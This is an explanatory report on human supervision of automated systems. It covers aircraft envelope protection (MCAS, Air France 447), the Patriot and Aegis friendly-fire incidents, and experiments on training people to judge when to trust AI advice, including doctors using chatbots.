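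The crew of this flight could probably have landed if the captain had described what he was doing or if they had left the flaps down. Some officials blamed the pilots. The FAA's head of aviation safety told members of Congress in February 2019 that the crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. But the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic." A design is a poor fit for ordinary crews if it requires them to respond faster than a test pilot did.

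The Ethiopian crash suggests that telling pilots about MCAS would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and evidently used them. But MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the captain had not fully trimmed it back up. With the electric trim off, the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the electric trim on again, which also allowed MCAS to act. They knew the procedure but had not had a chance to learn how difficult it would be to carry out. The captain had reportedly not trained in his airline's MAX simulator.

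The MAX's familiarity did hide what its pilots needed to know, but that was only part of the trouble. A version of MCAS that compared both sensors could have felt just as familiar without pushing the nose down in these circumstances. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers study how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure might cause, and then improve the design, the procedures or the training where necessary. Boeing rewrote the software, and in January 2020 it also recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

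### When protection stops: Air France 447

MCAS kept acting on false data, whereas Airbus's protections can shut off when data is unreliable. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected without prior warning. The flight controls switched to what Airbus calls alternate law, in which the pilots could still steer the aircraft but the normal protection against stalling no longer worked.

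This was a reasonable precaution, because a computer that acts on false readings to protect an aircraft may push it into a dive, as MCAS later did. But the pilots lost the protection just as they had to start flying by hand. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Both pilots then moved their control sticks in conflicting ways, and because the sticks on an A330 are not linked, neither could feel what the other was doing. The angle of attack went above 40 degrees and the aircraft fell at 10,000 feet a minute. All 228 people on board died.

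The warnings made it harder to understand what was happening. The French accident investigators, the BEA, found that the messages appearing one after another on the cockpit display did not help the crew work out that the probes were blocked or find the right procedure. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

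The BEA also found that the copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. In the thin air at that height, an aircraft responds differently to the controls and has a narrower range of safe speeds. The finding suggests that the pilots crashed because they had never learned the skill they needed. Their airline could have taught it in a simulator, but the hard limits had probably made that seem unnecessary. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that Airbus's approach had eroded pilots' skills by making them dependent on automation. That may be true in general, but the lack of training seems to be a simpler explanation for this crash.

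Protection can also lapse on a Boeing. In July 2013 the pilots of Asiana flight 214 were approaching San Francisco in a Boeing 777, whose automatic throttle would normally keep it from flying too slowly. Brennan and Li explain that one pilot's changes to the autopilot and throttle settings put the throttle into a rare mode without this protection. The aircraft slowed, came down short of the runway and hit a seawall. The NTSB found that the crew had relied too much on the automatic throttle, but also that neither Boeing's manuals nor the airline's had fully explained how it worked.

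Some crews cope well after losing these protections. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that suffered an engine explosion after leaving Singapore in November 2010. Debris damaged the electrical, hydraulic, fuel and braking systems, and the flight controls went into alternate law. The display gave the crew an enormous number of actions, sometimes repeating the same ones, while a fuel leak made the aircraft more and more unbalanced. The pilots eventually stopped working through the list, identified which systems still worked, and used that information to plan a landing, which succeeded.

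The Qantas crew had more than 90 minutes to deal with their alerts, while the Air France crew had only a few minutes, with the aircraft stalled for most of that time. Skilled operators can make up for a confusing display if they have time to think. Otherwise, they need either a warning that clearly shows what to do first or enough practice to know it already. The BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning for such failures, and after the MAX crashes the NTSB similarly asked for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

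### Comparing accident rates

Crash investigations can show how envelope protection fails, but not how often it works. When it stops a pilot from stalling, the aircraft lands normally and there is no crash to investigate. Estimating how many crashes it prevents would require comparing accidents per million flights in aircraft with and without it.

Airbus publishes such a comparison every year, sorting passenger jets into generations. The fourth and newest generation, aircraft with electronic flight controls and envelope protection, has the lowest rate of fatal accidents. Its advantage is especially clear in accidents where the crew lost control in flight, which envelope protection is meant to prevent.

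Airbus puts the Boeing 777 and 787 in the fourth generation along with its own aircraft, so the comparison between generations does not show that hard limits are better than soft ones. The 737 MAX belongs to the third generation, despite being newer than most of the fourth, so its two crashes count against the older designs. Airbus sells envelope protection, so it has an interest in the result. It could hardly conceal a fatal crash, but it decides how to group the aircraft and classify the accidents.

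The age of the aircraft and the airlines that fly them could also explain some of the difference. Newer aircraft tend to have better navigation equipment and better warnings of high ground, and well-run airlines may buy more of them. Suppose well-run airlines have 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and badly run ones have 1, whatever aircraft they fly. If well-run airlines make 90% of the flights in new aircraft but only 50% of those in old ones, the new aircraft will have 0.19 fatal accidents per million flights and the old ones 0.55. The new aircraft will seem almost three times as safe, even though their design has made no difference.

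Fatal accidents are also so rare that chance strongly affects the recorded rates. On average, an aircraft type with a true rate of 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights will have one in 10 million flights, but there is a 37% chance that it will have none and a 26% chance that it will have two or more. Comparisons between individual models are therefore much less reliable than comparisons between whole generations.

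Because there were few accidents to study, Brennan and Li examined incidents that crews had reported to a NASA database. They selected 94 reports each from Airbus and Boeing crews, and could use 89 of each. Automation problems started 61 of the Airbus incidents and 45 of the Boeing ones, while mechanical problems started 16 and 30. They found no sign that either company's philosophy had harmed its crews. However, because they chose equal numbers of reports, their figures cannot show which make has more incidents per flight. They also drew only on reports about automation, so the sample leaves out flights on which it worked without incident.

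The most persuasive part of the Airbus comparison is the pattern across types of accident. Better airlines should have fewer accidents of every kind, including landings that run off the end of the runway, whereas envelope protection should mainly reduce loss of control. Fourth-generation aircraft do particularly well on loss of control, so envelope protection probably explains some of their better record, though we cannot tell from these figures how much.

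## Whether training can keep crews in control: Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can fire without a human order. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy expected Aegis crews to judge for themselves. Few historical cases come closer to an experiment on whether doctrine and training can keep people in control of a machine. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

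### Where a person can intervene

An air-defence crew has to identify each object on its radar, called a track, and decide whether to fire at it. The evidence includes the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and its reply to a coded radio signal called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). Kahn and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe how Patriot and Aegis divide this work between people and computers.

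| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

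In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew switches on. The crew can use the three identification doctrines separately or together, and can limit automatic IFF checks to one area of the sky.

The last two rows match steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, so if the crew does nothing, Patriot holds its fire only in semi-automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) adds that the crew can also abort a missile already in flight.

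### The Tornado and the F-18

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that the Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.

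Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The crew had very little time to question the classification. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking account of soldiers when it develops equipment.)

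The crew also lacked evidence that might have corrected the mistake. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that a failure of the Tornado's IFF had contributed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed to the airmen to be working. The battery was also operating autonomously because of its communications equipment, which here seems to mean that it lacked full links to other units, not that it lacked a crew. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors from the British inquiry. One covers Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training. The others include the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules for firing at them and the routes that aircraft had to fly.

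It is not entirely clear whether a person approved each shootdown. Hawley traces both to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. But Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley says the batteries in the F-18 incident were in automatic mode. If both accounts are right, the crew that shot down the Tornado must have approved a wrong identification, so requiring a person's consent would not have saved the aircraft.

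After this loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missile, a PAC-3, uses its own seeker to find its target as it approaches. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the PAC-3 hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

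An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and he seems right. Under the improvised arrangement, one order had two meanings, "prepare" and "fire". Like the pilots who raised their wheels instead of their flaps, the director used a control that did something he did not intend.

### Two incidents or three

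US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so friendly fire made up 18% of their 11 engagements. With so few engagements, the system's underlying error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

Some sources count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot instead of two because they include one in which Patriot did not fire. The Defense Science Board explains that in this incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. All three deaths occurred in the two incidents in which Patriot fired.

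The Defense Science Board also compared the nine missiles with the roughly 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made in the same 30 days, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. This ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it will report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the crews' screens will then be friendly aircraft, and crews that trust the software will shoot some of them down.

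### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the investigations, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Much of the public evidence about Patriot's crews comes from this group, because the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry and the full Defense Science Board report are classified.

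A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person had authorised Safeguard to engage, the computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would have little time and would accept great risks. Patriot worked lower down, in airspace crowded with aircraft, where its software was far more likely to misidentify something. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode.

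This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles come in too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

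Hawley writes that the system had few "decision leverage points" in this mode, places where an operator could alter the engagement logic as it ran. Crews could let the computer engage targets or stop it, but had few options in between. To supervise it properly, an operator might want the system to keep engaging ballistic missiles but get approval before firing at anything that could be an aircraft.

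The designers nevertheless relied on the crew to catch the software's mistakes. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. No one tested whether operators could compensate for the errors. When tests exposed problems with human performance, officials often treated faults in the design as training issues to fix later, and mostly did not fix them.

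The training was largely rote drill, which the Army's investigators criticised. Hawley and colleagues describe the result as "if you see X, then do Y", with little thought in between. Drill works well for setting up a launcher, where the steps are always the same, but badly for an air battle, where the hardest task is to notice that X is not what it seems. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. The Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991.

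The last element was uncritical trust, which the investigators described as a culture of "trusting the system without question" and Hawley identified as automation bias. But Hawley mostly blamed people who had designed, tested and managed Patriot years earlier, and thought the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

Hawley says he foresaw much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything. The version published in 2005 already discusses the shootdowns, so we can't tell from it how specific the original was. He also makes a more modest claim, which is easier to accept, that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of errors a system will cause much better than when or how often people will make them.

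### Beyond human-centred design

Hawley and colleagues end their 2005 report by arguing, in a section called "Beyond Human-Centered Design", that even a well-designed system needs more highly skilled operators. Research on comparable jobs suggested that experts can follow a situation with less effort and recover their grasp of it faster after an interruption. If so, skill could partly make up for operators' limited attention.

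They argue that operators acquire such skill through deliberate practice, working on specific weaknesses with a coach who explains what went wrong. A crew member needs to know facts and rules, decide what the situation calls for, and know which buttons carry out the decision. Patriot courses taught the facts in the classroom and the buttons in the simulator but neglected decision-making.

In a later report, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) distinguish routine expertise, which crews use when everything works, from adaptive expertise, which they need when something fails. They warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the exercises, because the next failure will be different. They also list training for unreliable automation as an unsolved problem.

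Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that people in the field called the entry-level crew certificate a "learners permit." A certified crew could handle situations that were what they appeared to be. Turning a novice into even an entry-level expert would take at least 5,000 hours of practice, which is about two years of full-time work or almost ten years at ten hours a week. This figure, which they take from Don Norman, is for complex activities in general and was not measured on Patriot crews. They also say that an exercise loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who start to recognise it and play to win, so a long course needs many new exercises.

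### What retraining achieved

The Army's first large attempt at improvement combined new software, a new command post and new training. The software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to fix many of the faults the war had exposed. The command post would give the people making firing decisions a fuller picture than two soldiers could get inside a van. A test unit trained with both from autumn 2005 to summer 2006.

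Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance, reports that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". The organisers rewrote some events to work around what the crews could not do. Hawley's team then came under strong pressure to support releasing the software, on the promise that someone would fix the problems later.

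This was a failure for the Army, but it does not show that better training fails. The crews had not received the training that Hawley's group recommended, and they had not even mastered their ordinary training. As Hawley points out, nobody can tell from such a test how much the system and its operators each contributed to the errors.

A smaller project came closer to testing his ideas. His team worked with the Air Defense School to build a demonstration course for members of an operational Patriot unit, using separate training equipment, new exercises and expert instructors. *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, calls the results positive but gives no figures. Units could buy the equipment afterwards, but the Army did little to adopt deliberate practice, which his team had considered the most important part.

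The Army also added a setting to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It does what commanders had wanted standby to do, but making the system ready doesn't trigger an engagement. Hawley was mildly surprised that such design changes kept creating new training needs, because they altered how crews had to work. In the Armed Forces Journal article, he also supports his diagnosis by quoting someone outside his team, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had concluded from the most recent Patriot test that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

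By 2017 Hawley could list some improvements. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had increased oversight of decisions to fire. Exercises included incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learned how to question the system's identifications. But courses were not much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 continued, especially when events departed from the script.

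He had become less optimistic because the Army had not made the changes he thought necessary, and because he had begun to doubt that they would be enough. He was "no longer sure" what adequate training for supervising such a system would mean. Skilled intervention matters most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to simulate and which routine work does not prepare people for. He concluded that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The official requirement for "positive human control" did not help much, because nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console.

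This is a significant concession from a man who had spent years arguing for better training. But it does not show that training cannot work, because the Army never tried his full programme. He also did not want to abandon automation, since a crew that insists on approving each shot may be overwhelmed if an enemy fires many missiles at once. He asked for what he called prudent use, in which crews learn from experience when to trust the system, and developers let soldiers try prototypes while there is still time to change the design.

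### Aegis and Iran Air 655

The Navy organised Aegis around human judgement. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might not be working properly and told sailors to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

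The USS Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, it was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air flight 655 took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

Analysis of the incident found that Aegis had worked correctly. According to Kahn and colleagues, it identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They attribute the crew's mistake largely to extreme stress. The design may still have contributed, since a computer can have the right altitude while its display makes it hard to see whether an aircraft is climbing. But the crew would have done better to believe Aegis, so this was not a case of people deferring to a faulty machine.

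The contrast between the services is not clear-cut. The 1991 manual came out three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. It also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. Under that rule, a ship's crew that knew equipment could be unreliable could still have fired at the Tornado, because scepticism about a machine makes people safer only if the crew holds fire when in doubt.

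The Navy also decided that its training needed to change. Hawley and Mares summarise more than ten years of research after the Vincennes, which concluded that Aegis crews needed deeper expertise, practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and team training. Hawley later made similar recommendations for Patriot. But he found no mention of the Vincennes when he searched twenty years of MANPRINT documents on Patriot.

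### Whether better crews would have held fire

Neither doctrine prevented a disaster, but this does not show that they were equally safe. The Vincennes was in a battle at sea, while the Patriot units were defending fixed areas on land 15 years later, and the crews differed in size as well as training. A fair comparison would also require the number of harmless aircraft each system had tracked without incident, which nobody has published for either service. Two cases this different are not enough to separate the effect of training from that of design.

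The individual incidents are more informative. Better training could have prevented the loss of the F-18, because a tactical director who remembered the batteries' mode would have known what his order would do. Weapon Safe would have prevented that accidental launch more reliably, since it does not depend on anyone's memory. However, a crew that believed the false missile was real might still have consented to the launch.

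The Tornado is a harder case for both. The Patriot crew that shot it down, killing its crew, saw a missile on the screen and no friendly reply. Their rules allowed them to fire, and they had a few seconds to decide. An expert might have noticed something odd about the track, but many experts would probably have fired too. The more promising remedies didn't depend on the Patriot crew. Engineers could have tightened the criteria for classifying missiles, and commanders could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board later recommended. The board also found that the military's main IFF system had performed very poorly throughout the war, and that exercises before the war had revealed the problem.

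The crew of the Vincennes trusted their system too little. A course that taught only the lesson of Patriot, to doubt the computer, could have made that mistake more likely. Crews need to know when to doubt it, and Hawley's group had listed that part of training as unsolved.

Taking the firing decision away from Patriot crews was the measure that most clearly ruled out another such shootdown in 2003. After the F-18 shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again during the invasion. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the rule also took away most of Patriot's usefulness. It did no harm because Iraq happened to launch no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

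## Whether people can learn to use AI advice well

A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis from an AI system has to decide whether to believe it, much as a Patriot crew has to decide whether to believe a classification on a radar screen. Researchers can give people this kind of decision thousands of times with the right answers already known, which nobody can do in a real air battle. They have used such experiments to measure how well people take advice from AI, and to test training the people and changing the advice.

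### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is mostly about how well people use advice.

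The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which reflects how much individual scores vary. It includes a small correction for studies with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

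On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner had done better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The experiments therefore found augmentation on average, but not synergy. The researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the first figure may be too high. They found no signs of such bias in the second.

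Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but experiments with generative AI show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for these newer experiments and extract the results from 420 papers. Augmentation was slightly smaller than in the earlier experiments (g = 0.53), and the shortfall from synergy was slightly larger (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on the machine. In medicine, Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams essentially never achieved full complementarity.

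These averages combine two situations with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the studies found both outcomes with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
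|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this if we assume that each question had two possible answers, that the person's and the AI's errors were independent, and that the team kept every answer the two agreed on. The person and the AI would then have disagreed on about 36% of the bird pictures, and the team would have chosen correctly in 86% of those cases. They would have disagreed on about 48% of the hotel reviews, and the team would have chosen correctly in only about 60% of those cases, compared with 69% if it had always sided with the AI.

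The people judging hotel reviews would have done better if they had always followed the AI. But they would have needed to know that the AI was better at the task than they were, which is hard to know without seeing any right answers. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and more users will be in this position.

### Explanations and feedback

For their 2025 paper calling human learning an "understudied but promising lever", Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues went back to the same 74 studies and recorded how each was set up, to see what participants had a chance to learn. Participants typically had a single session with no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave outcome feedback, telling people the right answer after each case. An earlier survey they cite found feedback in only 6 of 124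 studies of AI-assisted decisions.

They then compared synergy in conditions with and without feedback, and repeated the comparison for conditions in which the AI explained its answers.

| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
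| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but the interval includes zero, so these teams may not have outperformed the better of the two. The evidence that feedback made a difference is stronger. Among the results with explanations, the data favoured models that included an effect of feedback over those that didn't, by about 21 to 1. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

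Explanations and feedback might depend on each other. Suppose a program classifies 100 photographs of skin lesions and highlights what it relied on. In 80 of them it relies on the lesion's edge and is right 72 times. In the other 20 it relies on colour and is right only 8 times. A doctor who is right 70% of the time by herself will get 80 right if she always follows the program. If she follows it only when it relies on the edge and decides the colour cases herself, she will get 72 + 14 = 86 right. She needs explanations to tell which answers depend on colour, and feedback to have a reason to suspect them. Without feedback, a highlighted patch of colour may make a wrong answer look well founded.

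She also needs enough cases to learn from. In a session of 30 cases, the program would rely on colour in about six. It is right on only 40% of such cases, but there is about an 18% chance that it would be right on at least four of the six, and she would then wrongly conclude that it is usually right when it relies on colour.

Explanations change the machine, while feedback helps the person learn. If Berger and colleagues are right, a team may do worse than the AI alone when the developer adds explanations and the employer offers no feedback. If explanations make people defer more, as Ryseff argued, they will raise scores whenever the AI is better than its users, without helping those users catch its mistakes. This would account for the association in *AutoAnalysis* between explanations and greater augmentation.

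However, this finding is only a correlation, because none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adding one of the original moderators each time, such as the type of task, and the direction of the results held throughout. This rules out some simple explanations, but not differences that nobody recorded. The most encouraging estimate also depends on very little evidence. Only four of the ten feedback studies included conditions with explanations, and one of those supplied tasks based on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions. Anything else these four studies had in common could have produced the result.

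The researchers also looked for learning within three studies with published case-by-case data. Over time, participants followed a better AI more closely, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence of learning, though it shows people learning to defer, which is easier than learning when not to. It is still unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, according to *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), idw's press release on the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

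Doctors seldom get such prompt feedback in practice, but a hospital could slip old cases with known outcomes into a doctor's ordinary work and tell her the result straight away. Even then, she would learn mainly about the AI's common mistakes.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Trainers can stage rare failures instead of waiting for them. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but this takes effort, and she has other tasks.

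*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an early experiment in which some trainees received false diagnoses and others were only told that the aid might fail. The trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But while the aid reported no faults, they watched the system no more closely than the others.

In 2008 the group tested the opposite kind of failure on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In a 100-minute test afterward, the aid missed two faults and then gave one false diagnosis.

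| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had practised with missed faults did far better at the first real failure. By the second, the other group had caught up, apparently because the first had taught them the same lesson. Such practice therefore matters little where failures are frequent and harmless, but it matters more where the first one could be fatal, as it could be for a pilot.

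The training didn't help with the false diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, with similar proportions in both groups. The training had taught students that the alarm was unreliable, but not that the aid was unreliable too. This supports Hawley's warning against drilling Patriot crews only on the events of 2003.

In 2010 the group tested false diagnoses again with a larger sample. For *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 students and warned them all to check the aid. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early false diagnosis followed the final one (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Those who had seen the early one also checked slightly more of the relevant readings throughout, 97% against 92%, without taking significantly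 longer.

Both experiments used students and tested them within hours of the failure, so they don't show whether the benefit would last for months in a job where little goes wrong. The second also shows that teaching people to check has limits, because five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw.

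These results only partly conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review from the same year by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who also worked on the Berlin experiments. The review concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. Training reduced the bias in the Berlin students but did not prevent it, since two of those trained still made the error. Instructions did not prevent it either. Everyone in the 2010 experiment was told to check the aid, yet one in five of those who had only the instructions followed it anyway. People seem to learn something from experiencing a failure that they don't learn from a warning.

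Staged failures teach people that a machine can be wrong, but not necessarily when. Onboarding is meant to teach new users where a particular AI tends to succeed and fail. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes teaching this with rules that a program learns and states in ordinary language. In the skin example, a suitable rule would be "decide for yourself when the program relies on colour." A user who receives the rule at the start doesn't have to work it out from six cases. But finding such rules requires a large collection of cases with known answers, and somebody may have to find new rules whenever the developer updates the system.

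### Teaching doctors about AI

The Pakistani computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues at LUMS have studied doctors who had taken a longer course. According to the university, the course lasted 20 hours and included how to recognise when AI is wrong. In the first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 licensed doctors worked through up to six written cases. Those who could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as well as ordinary resources scored 71.4% on average, while those with only ordinary resources scored 42.6%.

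The paper concludes that doctors need education in AI, but the trial did not test this. Both groups had taken the course, so the difference between them shows the effect of having GPT-4o, not of knowing how to use it.

Comparing this result with that of an American trial provides little evidence either way about whether training helps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. Nearly a third of these doctors had never used generative AI before. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) interprets this kind of contrast as a sign that AI may help more when doctors have been trained to use it. But the doctors in Pakistan did not score higher with AI than the Americans did (71% against 76%). They gained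 more because they scored so much lower without it. The two trials may also have differed in their cases and graders.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it. Yet according to LUMS, the doctors beat it in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that it seems to have missed. The doctors could evidently improve on its answers in some cases, but they didn't reliably recognize which ones.

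The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested how trained doctors respond to wrong advice. It randomly divided 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course into two groups. One group could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

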